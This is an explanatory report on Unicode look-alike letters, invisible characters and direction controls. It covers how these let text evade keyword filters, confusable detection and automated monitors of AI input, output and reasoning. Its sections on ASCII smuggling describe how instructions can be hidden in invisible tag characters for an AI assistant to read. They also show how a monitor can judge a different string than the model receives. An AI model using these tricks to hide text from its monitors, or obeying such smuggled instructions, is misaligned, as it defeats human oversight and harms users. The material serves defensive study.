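# Unicode Look-Alikes and Hidden Characters in the Automated Monitoring of AI Text

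## How the same text can differ for a person and a machine

Unicode, the standard that nearly all modern software uses to store text, gives a number to each letter, digit, punctuation mark and emoji. Programs save and send text as these numbers, but people see only the shapes that a font supplies for them. Different numbers can produce the same shape, or no shape at all, so two texts can look identical on a screen while a program treats them as different. Spammers have used this to evade email filters, and security researchers have shown that it can hide changes to program code from human reviewers. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers now rely on automated systems to read the input and output of language models.

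### Code points, encodings and glyphs

Unicode assigns each character a number called a code point. Code points are usually written as "U+" followed by the number in hexadecimal, so the capital letter A is U+0041 and the euro sign is U+20AC. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, puts the number of possible code points at 1,114,112 in *General Structure*, the chapter on the standard's design. Many of them still have no character.

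Computers store text as bytes, and an encoding is the rule for turning code points into bytes. The same code point can become different bytes in different encodings. MDN's *Code point*, a reference page for web developers, gives the example of the Cyrillic letter Ф (U+0424), which becomes D0 A4 in UTF-8 and 0424 in UTF-16. UTF-8 is by far the most common encoding on the web. It uses one byte for A, two for the pound sign, three for the euro sign and four for rarer characters. Software can convert between these encodings without losing anything, so a difference in bytes alone is harmless here, and the problems come from differences in the code points.

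A glyph is the shape that a font draws for one or more code points. Unicode leaves glyphs entirely to font makers, and code points and glyphs do not correspond one to one. The lowercase Cyrillic letter п has a single code point, but its usual italic shape differs between Russia and Serbia. The Latin o, the Cyrillic o and the Greek omicron are three code points that a reader cannot tell apart in most fonts.

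The Unicode Consortium had reasons for allowing that second case. It merges duplicate characters within a script but keeps scripts separate, partly because many older encodings did the same and text had to survive conversion from them. Merging look-alikes would also have caused trouble with capital letters. Three different characters look like a capital D with a bar through it, and each has its own lowercase form. If all three capitals shared one code point, a program could not tell which lowercase letter to produce.

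A program that compares two strings normally ignores these shapes. In the simplest form of matching described in *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2026), from the web standards body W3C, the program compares the code points directly. The strings are equal only if they have the same code points in the same order. A person compares glyphs instead, checking whether the strings look the same. Both comparisons are valid for their different purposes.

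### One letter stored in two ways

A harmless example is the letter é, which can be encoded in two ways. It has its own code point, U+00E9, but it can also be written as a plain e (U+0065) followed by an acute accent (U+0301). This accent is a combining character, which software draws on top of the letter before it. Documentation from the software company Rogue Wave uses this pair to explain how Unicode treats such cases. The two versions look alike on a screen with a decent font, but a program that compares code points treats them as different strings, one of length one and the other of length two. If it searches for a word encoded one way, it will miss the same word encoded the other way.

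Unicode kept the ready-made é from older standards so that existing text would convert cleanly. It also has a combining accent so that writers can build letters that have no single code point.

Unicode calls the two versions canonically equivalent, which informally means that they represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave the same. The Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* gives the exact definition, which is that two sequences are canonically equivalent if their full canonical decompositions, the results of taking their characters apart, are identical. Unicode publishes a table of these decompositions, and its entry for U+00E9 is U+0065 followed by U+0301.

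Normalization turns this definition into a procedure. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) describes four versions, two of which, NFD and NFC, deal only with canonical equivalence. For NFD, a program looks up every character in the table and replaces it with its parts, repeating the lookup in case a part has parts of its own. It then sorts the accents that follow each letter into a fixed order. A q with one dot above and one below looks the same whichever dot the writer typed first, and sorting means it is also stored the same way. If two marks sit in the same place and their order affects how the text looks, the program keeps that order.

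NFC goes through the same steps and adds one. Starting from the front of the string, the program looks for pairs that have a ready-made equivalent and puts the single character back. So both versions of é end up as U+0065 U+0301 under NFD, and both end up as U+00E9 under NFC. Either form will do for a comparison, as long as both strings have gone through the same one. (The other two versions, NFKC and NFKD, also remove differences of style such as superscripts, and lose information by doing it.)

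The Unicode Consortium's FAQ *Normalization* recommends NFC for general text and states that programs should always treat canonically equivalent strings as equal. Most text is already in NFC, but Apple's older file system, HFS+, stored file names in a variant of NFD, so a file's name could accidentally differ from the same name in a document.

However, NFC and NFD apply only the mappings in the table, which has no entry linking the Cyrillic o to the Latin one, so both come through unchanged. Normalization also misses some look-alikes within the Latin alphabet. A letter with a bar through it may have its own code point, and a plain letter followed by a combining bar (U+0335) may look just like it, but Unicode does not treat the two as equivalent, so normalization leaves them different. The Unicode Consortium lists this as a security issue because it creates more opportunities for spoofing.

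### Confusables, invisible characters and direction controls

A confusable is a character or string that looks like another but has different code points. When the shapes are the same or nearly the same, people also call them homoglyphs. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) shows the word "paypal" twice, once in Latin letters and once with the Cyrillic small letter а (U+0430) in place of the Latin a (U+0061). People need the Cyrillic letter to write Russian, Bulgarian and many other languages. The same document defines a comparison form called the skeleton, which is identical for any two strings that the document counts as confusable.

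An invisible character is a code point that software normally draws as nothing. Many of these characters control whether neighbouring letters join or where a line may break. Persian letters, for example, connect to one another within a word, and the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) keeps two of them from connecting without adding a space. This can change what a Persian reader understands. The Unicode Consortium gives a six-letter Persian word that means "names of" without the non-joiner and "a letter" with it.

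The group also includes the zero-width space, the soft hyphen (which marks where a word may break) and the tag characters. The tag characters, in the block from U+E0000 to U+E007F, are an invisible copy of the basic Latin characters, now used mainly to build a few flag emojis.

Unicode stores text in "logical order", which is roughly the order in which someone types it. Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left on the screen, so when a sentence mixes them with English, the order on the screen differs from the order in memory. Software works out the display order from the letters themselves. In its specification for mixed-direction text, the Unicode Consortium (2026) gives the example of the stored sentence "car is THE CAR in arabic", where capitals stand for Arabic letters. On the screen, the capitals would appear as "RAC EHT", which is the correct order for someone reading Arabic from right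 to left.

The automatic text order is occasionally wrong, and a writer can correct it with one of twelve direction controls, invisible characters that change the order in which text appears. One of these, the right-to-left override (U+202E), forces the characters after it to run from right to left. The specification's example of a proper use is a part number that mixes English letters, digits and Hebrew letters. The Unicode Consortium advises writers to avoid the overrides wherever possible because of security concerns.

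These controls affect only how text is displayed, and its stored order stays the same. Under the specification, software should also ignore them when comparing or parsing text, but a plain comparison of code points still includes them.

### Invisible in which program?

Whether a character is visible depends on the software that displays it. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, first posted in October 2025, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) measured how much this varies. They wanted to help authors find out whether someone had trained a language model on their documents. An author would put patterns of invisible characters into a text before publishing it and later check whether the model reproduced them. This required characters that nobody would notice.

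They began with the 235 code points in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories and displayed them in a terminal (the window in which programmers type commands), a text document and a CSV file, a simple format for tables. They removed every character that showed a visible symbol, such as the Arabic number sign (U+0600), or disturbed the layout, such as the right-to-left override. That left 130. They then dropped nine more because these were connected with text direction, leaving an alphabet of 121 for the marks.

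The count of 130 invisible characters applies to three kinds of display and is not a total for Unicode. Li and colleagues say that invisibility may depend on context and that some of the 130 may produce a mark or a gap in certain browsers or editors. Their starting list also left out some characters, such as variation selectors, which choose between the text style and the picture style of an emoji and belong to a Unicode category the test did not cover.

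In a PDF set in DejaVu Sans, only 20 of the 130 characters both stayed invisible and could be recovered by a program. In Helvetica, only two did. When a person copied the text instead, the result depended on the viewer. Evince and Gmail's built-in viewer returned all 20 characters, Chrome returned 19, Acrobat Reader six and Firefox none. Two people who copy the same paragraph from the same PDF can therefore get different strings without being able to see the difference. By contrast, all 130 characters survived on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub, although two of the sites rewrote some of them in an escaped form in the page source.

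### Four readers, and the monitors among them

It helps to keep four readers apart, because each works from something different.

A person reads glyphs in the order they appear on screen. A keyword rule, the simplest kind of filter, looks for a listed sequence of code points, so a rule that lists "paypal" in Latin letters does not match the version with Cyrillic letters unless the text has been changed first. A compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run, reads the code points in their stored order, regardless of how they are displayed. A language model reads tokens, the units into which a tokenizer has cut the stored text, and does not see the glyphs unless it is given an image of them. Li and colleagues found that ten tokenizers, including those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, registered the hidden characters selected for the study, so characters that a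 person cannot see can still reach a model.

Programs can also differ from one another in how they process the same text. In *Data interference*, Di Cristofaro (2025) tested three tools that linguists use to count words in large collections of text. He gave them a version of "No matter what, love is love!" with emojis and look-alike letters added. By his count, a human would find eight words, seven of them different. One tool counted nine words and the other two counted 13, but of those 13, one tool counted 11 different words and the other counted 12. The results differed partly because a single emoji can consist of several code points held together by an invisible joiner. This is only one short sentence, and it involved no attempt to deceive.

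A monitor is any automated system that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or reasoning traces and flags or blocks some of them. An input filter checks what a model receives from users, documents or web pages. An output classifier checks an answer before it reaches the user. A reasoning-trace monitor looks for signs of misconduct in the text a model writes while working towards an answer. An automated code reviewer checks the programs that an AI system writes or changes. Any of these monitors may be a keyword rule, a small trained classifier or another language model, and it takes in text the way that type of machine reader does.

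After a monitor checks a text, the text goes to another reader, often of a different kind: a model after an input filter, a person after an output classifier, or a compiler after a code reviewer. Software may also delete, rewrite or reorder some of the text between the check and that reader. The monitor may not judge the same text that the next reader receives. For example, a filter might check a cleaned copy while the model receives the original, or check the original while the model receives the cleaned copy. In both cases, the filter would judge a different string from the one the model reads.

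## Look-alike letters and the standard test for them

Look-alike letters first became a security concern in domain names, the part of a web address that identifies a site. Around 2000, internet standards bodies began work on a system for domain names in non-Latin alphabets, so that a Russian newspaper, for example, could register its name in Russian letters. In December 2001, Gabrilovich and Gontmakher pointed out in a short paper, *The Homograph Attack*, that a fraudster could use such a system to register a name that looked identical to an existing one, because the Russian letters а, е, р and у look the same as the Latin a, e, p and y. To prove it, they registered a copy of microsoft.com that contained the Russian letters с and о.

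The paper describes a hoax from April 2000, when a fake Bloomberg page about a takeover sent a company's shares up 31%, even though the page's address was only a row of numbers. The designers of the new system had already banned some confusing characters, such as the many variants of the dash, but they could not reasonably ban the Cyrillic letters а and о, which the paper calls "perfectly legitimate".

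Gabrilovich and Gontmakher considered banning names that mix alphabets, but thought a ban would block useful ones such as CNNenEspañol.com. (Unicode counts ñ as a Latin letter, so a ban based on Unicode's scripts would allow that name.) They also suggested that a browser could keep a map of identical letters and use it to check whether a requested name resembles an existing one. The test Unicode later standardized works in much the same way.

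### Deceptive names in practice

By February 2005 most browsers other than Internet Explorer could display the new names, and the attack worked in them. In *The state of homograph attacks*, Kovacs (2005) circulated an advisory by Eric Johanson with links to a demonstration page. The page's address looked like paypal.com but contained a Cyrillic а. Its name in the domain name system was xn--pypal-4ve.com, the Punycode version. Punycode encodes names in other alphabets using only basic Latin letters, digits and hyphens.

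The problem affected Firefox, Safari and Opera. Mozilla told Firefox users how to switch the feature off while it looked for a better solution. Opera replied that it had implemented the names correctly and would not change anything. The browser did go to exactly the address in the link, but this didn't help people who thought they were visiting PayPal.

The same trick still works on the sender's address in an email. According to *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026), many email programs show the decoded letters of a domain instead of its Punycode.

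User names have the same weakness. *Create countermeasure against "Unicode forgery"*, Leister's report to the developers of the chat server Prosody, describes a user who registered the name "admin" with a Cyrillic а. The server had two different user names, but they looked the same to people in the chat.

Attackers also took over accounts at the music service Spotify, which disclosed the problem in 2013. In *Creative usernames and Spotify account hijacking*, Spotify traced it to the function that converted the name a user typed at registration into a canonical user name, the single agreed form of that name. *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, a survey of systems that detect look-alikes, explains that running the function on its own output could give a different result. Spotify had to stop creating new accounts until it could prevent the attack. Canonicalization can therefore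 cause a security problem if it is done badly.

### The skeleton, step by step

The Unicode Consortium's test for look-alikes is in *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard #39, or UTS #39). The current version, 18.0, dates from August 2026. The standard is about identifiers, which are strings that each name one particular thing, such as an internet domain, a user account or a variable in a program.

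The test uses a data file called confusables.txt, which gives a prototype for each character it covers. A prototype is a character, or a short sequence of characters, that stands for a shape. The Cyrillic с has the Latin c as its prototype, and so does a Coptic letter of the same shape. The prototype of œ is the sequence o, e. Any character the file doesn't cover is its own prototype. *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing* counts 6,565 characters covered by the file before the 2026 revision.

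To compute what the standard calls the internal skeleton of a string, a program does the following:

1. It converts the string to NFD, which separates letters from their accents.
2. It removes every character with the Unicode property "default ignorable", a group that includes the zero-width space and the soft hyphen.
3. It replaces each remaining character with its prototype.
4. It converts the result to NFD again.

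For the two versions of "paypal", one in Latin letters and the other with the Cyrillic а (U+0430), the first step changes nothing because there are no accents to separate. The second step also changes nothing because there are no invisible characters to remove. In the third step, the program looks up U+0430 and replaces it with its prototype, the Latin a, while the Latin letters stay as they are. The fourth step changes nothing. Both strings are now "paypal" in Latin letters, so they have the same skeleton and the standard counts them as confusable.

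The final conversion is needed because a prototype can bring in new accents, which may not be in the order that NFD requires. For example, the file's prototype for ≑ (U+2251) was once an equals sign followed by its two dots in the wrong order.

The standard's full skeleton also puts the characters into display order before the first step. This affects Arabic and Hebrew text but not a name like "paypal".

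Because a skeleton is itself a string, a website can store the skeleton of every existing user name and check a new name with a single lookup. The Consortium compares skeletons to hash codes, the short values that programs use to find matching records quickly. Computing the internal skeleton of a skeleton leaves it unchanged, which is the property that Spotify's function lacked. Even the Consortium's own data did not guarantee this in every case before version 7.0.

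Software that checks for confusables does not always follow these steps. Of the twelve systems in *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, five used NFD, as the standard requires, and one used NFC. Four did not normalize at all, and the other two treated normalization as a separate stage. The paper also lists 31 characters that NFKC and confusables.txt map to different letters.

### Detecting mixed scripts

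The skeleton test compares two strings. UTS #39 also defines a test for a single string, which checks whether all of its characters could belong to the same writing system.

Unicode records which scripts each character is used in. UTS #39 adds some combined writing systems to these records, because Japanese, for instance, normally mixes several scripts and a check should not flag it for that. Digits, punctuation and other shared characters count as belonging to every script. This gives each character c a set of scripts, A(c). The resolved script set of a string is the overlap of the sets for all its characters:

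A(c₁) ∩ A(c₂) ∩ … ∩ A(cₙ)

If nothing is left in the overlap, the string is mixed-script. Otherwise it is single-script. The standard illustrates this with several versions of the word "circle" and a short Japanese string. (The table leaves out a Chinese writing system that also uses Latin letters.)

| String | Characters | Resolved script set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Latin | Latin | Single-script |
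| СігсӀе | Cyrillic | Cyrillic | Single-script |
| Сirсlе | Latin and Cyrillic | Empty | Mixed-script |
| Circ1e | Latin and the digit 1 | Latin | Single-script |
| 𝖢𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾 | Mathematical letters | All scripts | Single-script |
| ねガ | Hiragana and katakana | Japanese | Single-script |

Only the version that combines Latin and Cyrillic letters fails. The digit 1 and the mathematical letters pass because they belong to every script. The skeleton test does catch the digit, since the prototype of 1 is the letter l.

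The Consortium uses resolved script sets to divide confusable pairs into classes. Two confusable strings are single-script confusables if their resolved script sets share at least one script. The standard's example is "ljeto", the Croatian word for summer, which can begin with either the two letters l and j or a single character (U+01C9) that looks like the pair. Both versions are in Latin script.

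If the sets have nothing in common, the strings are mixed-script confusables. The two versions of "paypal" are an example, because the one with the Cyrillic а has an empty set. Mixed-script confusables are also whole-script confusables if each string is single-script. The standard's example is "scope" in Latin letters and "ѕсоре" in Cyrillic.

### Names written wholly in another alphabet

The Cyrillic "ѕсоре" passes a check for mixed scripts because all its letters are Cyrillic. By 2017 Chrome, Firefox and Opera relied on such a check and showed a domain name in Punycode if it mixed alphabets. Zheng (2017) showed in *Phishing with Unicode Domains* that this was not enough. He had bought a domain name written entirely in Cyrillic letters, and all three browsers displayed it as "apple.com". Fortune (2017) reported that Safari, Internet Explorer and Edge appeared to be unaffected, although Zheng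 warned that Internet Explorer would also display it this way on a computer with Russian enabled.

Zheng reported the problem to the makers of Chrome and Firefox in January 2017. Google had a fix by late March and released it in Chrome 58. Firefox's developers decided not to change the browser, arguing that whole-script look-alikes "can't be detected programmatically" and that domain registries should deal with them or, if they didn't, the owners of the real names should.

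That seems too strong, because UTS #39 defines a way to detect whole-script confusables. In principle, a program takes all the strings that are confusable with a name and discards any that share a script with it. If any remaining string is single-script, the name has a whole-script confusable.

The Consortium acknowledges that the procedure is likely to flag many legitimate strings in both Latin and Cyrillic, because so many letters in the two alphabets look alike. For example, it would flag the ordinary English word "scope" as well as its Cyrillic copy. The test can show that a look-alike exists, but not which of the two names is fake.

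The Consortium also suggests looking at the context. The Cyrillic version of "circle" would be normal in front of .рф, the Cyrillic ending for Russian domains, but a browser might warn about it in front of .com. This is only a rough guide, because a legitimate site can have a name in one script and an ending in another.

### False alarms, gaps and changing data

The skeleton test also flags too much because it treats similarity as transitive. If X looks like Y and Y looks like Z, then X and Z have the same skeleton, even if nobody would mistake one for the other. For example, the Turkish dotless ı and the ordinary i look the same with an acute accent, so the standard treats them as equivalent without the accent too. Scoring how close two characters are would have needed much more computation and better data, so the Consortium chose the simpler method and accepts that the test may be "overly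 inclusive".

People find most of the listed pairs confusing. *ShamFinder* (2019), which presents a system for detecting deceptive domain names, had 28 people rate 30 of Unicode's look-alikes for lowercase Latin letters. The median rating was 4, which the paper describes as "confusing", while randomly chosen pairs mostly scored near the bottom of the scale. But participants often rated a few of Unicode's pairs "very distinct", including one for the letter u and two for y. The sample was too small to show how common such pairs are in the full file, which has thousands of entries.

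Whether two characters look alike also depends heavily on the font. In June 2026, the security company Whisper rendered pairs from confusables.txt in the fonts of three browser set-ups and found 2,402 that looked alike on screen. Only 400 of these, about one in six, were confusable in all three set-ups. Whisper also does not treat similarity as transitive in its own data, because doing so brings back "phantom edges", its term for links between characters that do not look alike. A match in confusables.txt is therefore better treated as a reason to look more closely than as proof that a reader would be fooled.

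The file also has gaps. *Response to PRI 451*, a comment sent to the Consortium in 2022, compared it with rules published by ICANN, the organization that coordinates domain names. For those rules, panels of local experts and users had decided which characters should be mutually exclusive in domain names. Some pairs they chose mainly because the characters look alike were missing from confusables.txt.

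More importantly for automated monitoring, a filter that relies on this file is using data collected mainly for a different purpose, since the Consortium mostly collects pairs that a person might mistake for each other. In a working paper for version 18.0, a Unicode Consortium group noted that it does not collect data on "gatekeeper-confusable" strings, which are meant to slip past filters, and recommended deleting a paragraph about them from UTS #39. However, the data can still include characters used this way. In the same paper, the group added the inverted exclamation mark (¡) as a confusable for the letter i because the two look alike, and remarked that people use it both playfully and to get around simple filters.

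The data also change from one version to the next. Constable (2026), in *Unicode 18.0 Beta Review Opens for Feedback*, announced "significant revisions" to confusables.txt. Some don't affect the results. According to the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*, many of the deleted lines were for characters that never appear in NFD, so the test had never used them. Other revisions do affect the results, because the Consortium added new pairs and corrected mistakes as it worked through part of a large backlog of public suggestions. One correction fixed a typing error that had linked a letter from India's Warang Citi script to z instead of y.

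As a result, two strings can be confusable in one version of Unicode and not in another. The Consortium does not promise that the mappings will stay the same, so anyone who stores skeletons has to recompute them after an update. Two systems that exchange skeletons must also use the same version.

### From names to running prose

Even for identifiers, the Consortium warns against using the skeleton as a cleaned-up version of the text, stating that the mappings should "definitely not" be used to normalize them. A skeleton can be a "hodgepodge of different scripts", unsuitable for showing to users. It can also change a name by replacing a 1 with an l. This does no harm if the program only compares two skeletons and then discards them, because both have been changed in the same way.

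The damage would be more obvious in ordinary text, where every 1 in a date or price would become a letter. With the mappings added for version 18.0, the ¡ that opens a Spanish exclamation would become an i. The Unicode Consortium also added the danda, the mark that ends a sentence in Hindi, as a confusable for the vertical bar (|). That mapping helps when checking short technical strings, but it would remove the full stops from a Hindi text.

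AI monitors mostly read prose, and the standard's other tools also fit that poorly. UTS #39 recommends keeping many characters out of identifiers but states that this does not affect their use in general text. Since version 15.0, for instance, its default rules have excluded the zero-width non-joiner, which Persian writers need. Mixed scripts are also much more common in prose, where an English sentence may quote a Russian name. For email, the standard has strict rules for the address itself but lets the display name in front of it, which is closer to ordinary writing, contain mixed scripts and emojis.

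The skeleton test also needs something to compare the text with. A registry can check a new name against the names it already holds, but a monitor that receives a paragraph usually has no original, so it would need something else, such as a list of words or phrases. It could instead replace look-alikes directly, using a smaller table chosen for the purpose. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-written text, used a table of only 47 mappings, whereas Unicode's full list has 1,861 mappings to basic Latin characters.

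## Invisible characters in email filtering

An invisible character adds a code point between two letters of a word without replacing any letters, whereas a look-alike replaces the letter it resembles. Senders of phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money, have used invisible characters for years to try to evade filters. In 2026, one campaign used them in more than two million messages on its busiest days, and Microsoft published an unusually detailed account of it.

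### How an undrawn character breaks a keyword

Microsoft's example from that campaign is the word "funding". A keyword rule that lists the word searches a message for its seven code points in a row. In the phishing emails, the word appeared as fun⟨U+E0020⟩ding, where U+E0020 is the tag space, an invisible copy of the ordinary space. The rule finds no match because the extra code point separates the n from the d.

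The recipient's email program receives the same eight code points but normally displays nothing for U+E0020, so the two halves of the word appear side by side and the person reads "funding".

A more flexible search pattern has the same problem unless its author allowed for invisible characters between the letters. A filter that deletes these characters before searching will still find the word.

### Soft hyphens and word joiners

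In August 2021, Microsoft described several phishing campaigns that used invisible characters to break up keywords in the email's body or subject line. It named two, the soft hyphen (U+00AD) and the word joiner (U+2060), which prevents a line break. Microsoft's tracking data showed a steady increase in the use of both.

In one example, the sender put a soft hyphen between each letter of a red heading. The hyphens stayed invisible until the reader made the window too narrow to fit the heading on one line. In another, the text of a link to a fake Microsoft sign-in page had invisible characters throughout. Some senders put them in every word of the message, especially the names of Microsoft and its products.

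Microsoft stressed that the characters are not malicious in themselves, since writers use them for ordinary formatting. A filter that blocked every email with a soft hyphen would also block legitimate mail. Microsoft was suspicious of the otherwise unexplained rise in their use.

The same account covers a related trick that uses only ordinary characters. Senders add extra letters to a word and set their font size to zero so that the email program doesn't show them. A July 2021 campaign used this trick in fake voicemail notices. It has the same effect on a keyword rule, but deleting invisible code points would not remove the extra letters. Microsoft's filter had been blocking such emails for many years, although senders still used the trick regularly.

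Phishers were still using soft hyphens four years later. Kopriva (2025), in *A phishing with invisible characters in the subject line*, examined an email that had them in both the subject and the body. He noticed it because the subject looked strange in Outlook's message list, though it looked normal once he opened the email. So a character that is invisible in one part of a program may be noticeable in another. Kopriva considered the trick common in the body of phishing emails but unusual in subject lines. In a quick search, he found only one earlier mention of its use in subject lines, from Microsoft in 2021.

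### A hunt for hidden AI instructions

Kochavi and Wolstencroft's team found the 2026 campaign while working on protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions for an AI assistant in a web page, document or email that the assistant will read. Microsoft published their report, *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, on September 3, 2026.

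Tag characters are suited to hiding instructions because they copy the basic Latin characters invisibly. An attacker can write a whole instruction in them that a person won't see, but an assistant that receives the raw text may decode and follow it. Security researchers call this "ASCII smuggling", after the older standard that covers the basic Latin characters. The technique appeared often in their articles, talks and software tools during 2025.

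To find such messages, Microsoft wrote a signature, a rule that searches emails for a telltale pattern. The first version flagged any message that contained a tag character, but it repeatedly caught a small number of legitimate messages too. The researchers found that all of these contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales.

Unicode builds these three flags out of tag characters. The flag of Wales consists of the code point for a plain flag (U+1F3F4), five tag characters spelling "gbwls", and U+E007F, which marks the end. Software that supports the emoji draws the sequence as one Welsh flag. The tag characters were used as Unicode now intends, but the rule checked only whether they were present, so it could not distinguish this use from an attack.

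The researchers solved the problem by excluding the three flags. Most of the remaining hits were also harmless and came from email security systems, mailbox providers, and researchers forwarding or testing messages with tag characters in them. This gave Microsoft a baseline, and a sudden rise above it would suggest that someone had begun to abuse the characters.

### The campaign from February to May

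On Sunday, February 8, 2026, the signature matched roughly 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million. Most of the emails came from around 150 sender domains with finance-related names and advertised business loans and lines of credit.

The researchers opened a sample expecting to find instructions for AI assistants. Instead, the emails used a single tag character, the tag space, as a separator inside common financial words. The tag characters did not spell out any hidden message, so this was not, strictly speaking, ASCII smuggling. The sender had reused the old soft-hyphen trick with a character that AI security research had made famous.

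For the first few weeks, the sender sent between 1 and 2.37 million messages each weekday, peaking on February 26. The campaign almost stopped at weekends, which Microsoft regards as typical of scheduled bulk sending. By late March, the weekday volume had fallen by roughly 80%. It dropped sharply again after May 15, and only a small number of matching messages continued into mid-June, with occasional spikes.

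Microsoft's report gives two peak dates for the campaign. February 26 was the highest day overall, while February 11, with over 2.3 million messages, was the highest day in a chart that covers only the week before and the week after the campaign's start. The dates are therefore consistent, although The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* treats them as a contradiction.

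Though large, the campaign was a small part of all phishing. Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first three months of 2026, or around 92 million a day. If the two counts are comparable, the campaign's volume on its busiest day was less than 3% of that average.

The dates also cover only the use of tag characters, and the operation itself was older. According to The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026), the security company Fortra had described it in September 2025. It was then sending thousands of AI-generated emails to people who had applied for loans from the US Small Business Administration, apparently to collect detailed business and financial information. Microsoft found that the operation began without tag characters and continued after it had largely stopped using them.

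### What caught the messages

Microsoft reports that its filter still flagged over 99% of the messages, using layers that did not depend on detecting the tag characters. Some of these layers check the reputation of the sender, the sending computer or the links. Others look for imitations of well-known brands, check whether the sender is authorized to use the domain, or apply machine learning to the whole message.

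Most of these checks don't need the word "funding". Those that did look for it could often find it in the sender's domain, since eight of the twenty busiest sender domains on February 9 contained "funding" in ordinary letters. About 92% of the volume over two measured weeks also came from a single block of network addresses, which disguising words in the text did not hide.

The campaign therefore exposed a possible gap in one layer, literal keyword matching, rather than a failure of the whole filter. The Next Web goes further and says the campaign "failed". That fairly describes Microsoft's results, but Microsoft could measure only its own filter and warns that others may handle these characters differently.

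The 99% figure is Microsoft's count for its own product, and the remainder could still be a large number of messages. If the same share applied on February 26, up to about 23,000 messages could have escaped the other layers that day, although the rule for tag characters may have caught them. Microsoft considers machine-learning classifiers a more valuable target than keyword rules, because a split word may reach them as unfamiliar tokens. But it gives no breakdown by layer and no comparison with the same emails in plain form, so we can't know whether the tag characters made the classifiers any less accurate.

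A filter can also flag a message without blocking it. IRONSCALES, a company that sells a competing email filter, describes a message that very probably belonged to the same campaign. It used the same tag character, came from the same block of network addresses, and had a link that went through one of the names on Microsoft's list of the busiest senders. Microsoft's filter gave it a spam confidence level of 6, which IRONSCALES calls "spammy but not blocked". The message also passed all three standard checks on the sender's domain. Such checks can confirm that an email comes from the domain it claims, but not that the domain's owner is honest.

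IRONSCALES reports that its own system stopped the message because the linked website had a bad reputation and several organizations had already reported it. Keyword rules fail on the raw text, but they work if the filter deletes the tag characters first. IRONSCALES therefore seems too pessimistic in concluding that content filters have a structural problem here that tuning cannot fix.

A spokesperson for ActiveCampaign, the email marketing company whose service the sender used, told Microsoft that the company had tested the trick and that messages with invisible characters "receive the same moderation verdicts as their unobfuscated equivalents". The company also treats heavy use of such characters as suspicious.

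If that was already true in February, the emails would have got through ActiveCampaign's moderation without the tag characters. Getting the same verdict for both versions shows that invisible characters don't affect the moderation, but the verdict can still be wrong for both. The service delivered a very large number of phishing emails, whatever verdict its moderation gave them. The statement describes a test the company ran on its own systems, and Microsoft's report includes no results from it.

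### Reading the message as a picture

As another defence, Microsoft's filter can take a picture of the message as it would appear on screen and extract the words with optical character recognition (OCR), instead of using the stored text. The tag space is invisible in the picture, so the OCR software reads "funding", as the recipient does. The filter can then apply its usual analysis to the extracted text.

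This brings the filter closer to the first of the four readers described earlier, the person who reads glyphs. Unlike deleting a fixed list of characters, it doesn't require anyone to know in advance which characters are invisible. It should also handle letters at font size zero, which use ordinary code points but don't appear in the picture. Microsoft doesn't report how many of the campaign's messages OCR caught, so OCR's contribution to the 99% is unknown.

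OCR suits phishing detection because a phishing email has to be readable to its victim. It is a poor way to find the hidden AI instructions that Microsoft was originally looking for, because an image of the email omits text hidden from people. A filter has to examine the stored characters to find those instructions.

### Normalizing text and counting rare characters

Microsoft's main advice is to "normalize before you match". A filter should remove tag characters and other invisible code points from an email's subject and body before applying any keyword rule or search pattern. Microsoft recommends the same step for email that an AI assistant will read, because it also removes instructions written in tag characters.

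"Normalize" has a broader meaning here than in the Unicode standard. Unicode's four normalization forms don't remove the tag space, so converting all text to NFC would not help against this campaign. Stripping, which deletes invisible characters, is the step that matters. Microsoft also suggests checking that existing filters cover the tag characters, since spammers have used them less often than the zero-width space and developers may have overlooked them.

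The second lesson is to treat the characters themselves as evidence. Tag characters hardly ever occur in ordinary email, apart from the three flags, so a message that contains them is suspicious regardless of its wording. Using them to make an email look harmless can therefore make it easier to detect. A filter that applies both lessons has to record the characters before deleting them.

The signature's precision depends on what other mail is arriving at the time. During the campaign, about 96% of the messages it matched came from the finance-themed senders. Before February 9, it matched mostly harmless messages, even with flag emoji excluded. For a more precise rule, Microsoft recommends combining the tag characters with the pattern of finance-themed sender names, and using details of how the mail was sent as supporting evidence.

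The lesson also doesn't extend to every invisible character. Soft hyphens and the zero-width non-joiner have ordinary uses, so their presence alone is much weaker evidence about a message. Such a signal also works only while the sender keeps using the character. When this operation largely gave up tag characters in May, a filter that relied on them would have largely stopped detecting it, even though the phishing continued.

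## Direction controls and hidden text in code review

The phishing emails contained words that a person could read but a keyword rule missed. In code review, the person can be the one deceived, because they check the code as it appears on a screen while the compiler acts on the stored text. An attacker can exploit this with code that looks harmless to the reviewer but does something else when compiled. In November 2021, two researchers showed that direction controls made this possible in many of the most widely used programming languages.

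### From stored order to displayed order

Software uses the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm to decide the display order of text that mixes scripts. The algorithm first gives every character a type. Letters are "strong" because they have a direction of their own. Most digits are "weak" and spaces are "neutral", so their position depends partly on the characters around them.

The algorithm then assigns each character a level. Text on an even level runs left to right, and text on an odd level runs right to left. In the Unicode Consortium's earlier example, "car is THE CAR in arabic", the English words are on level 0. All seven characters of "THE CAR" are on level 1, including the space, which takes the level of the letters on either side. Software reverses the level-1 text on the screen. It also mirrors paired symbols in right-to-left text, so a stored "less than" sign appears as a "greater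 than" sign.

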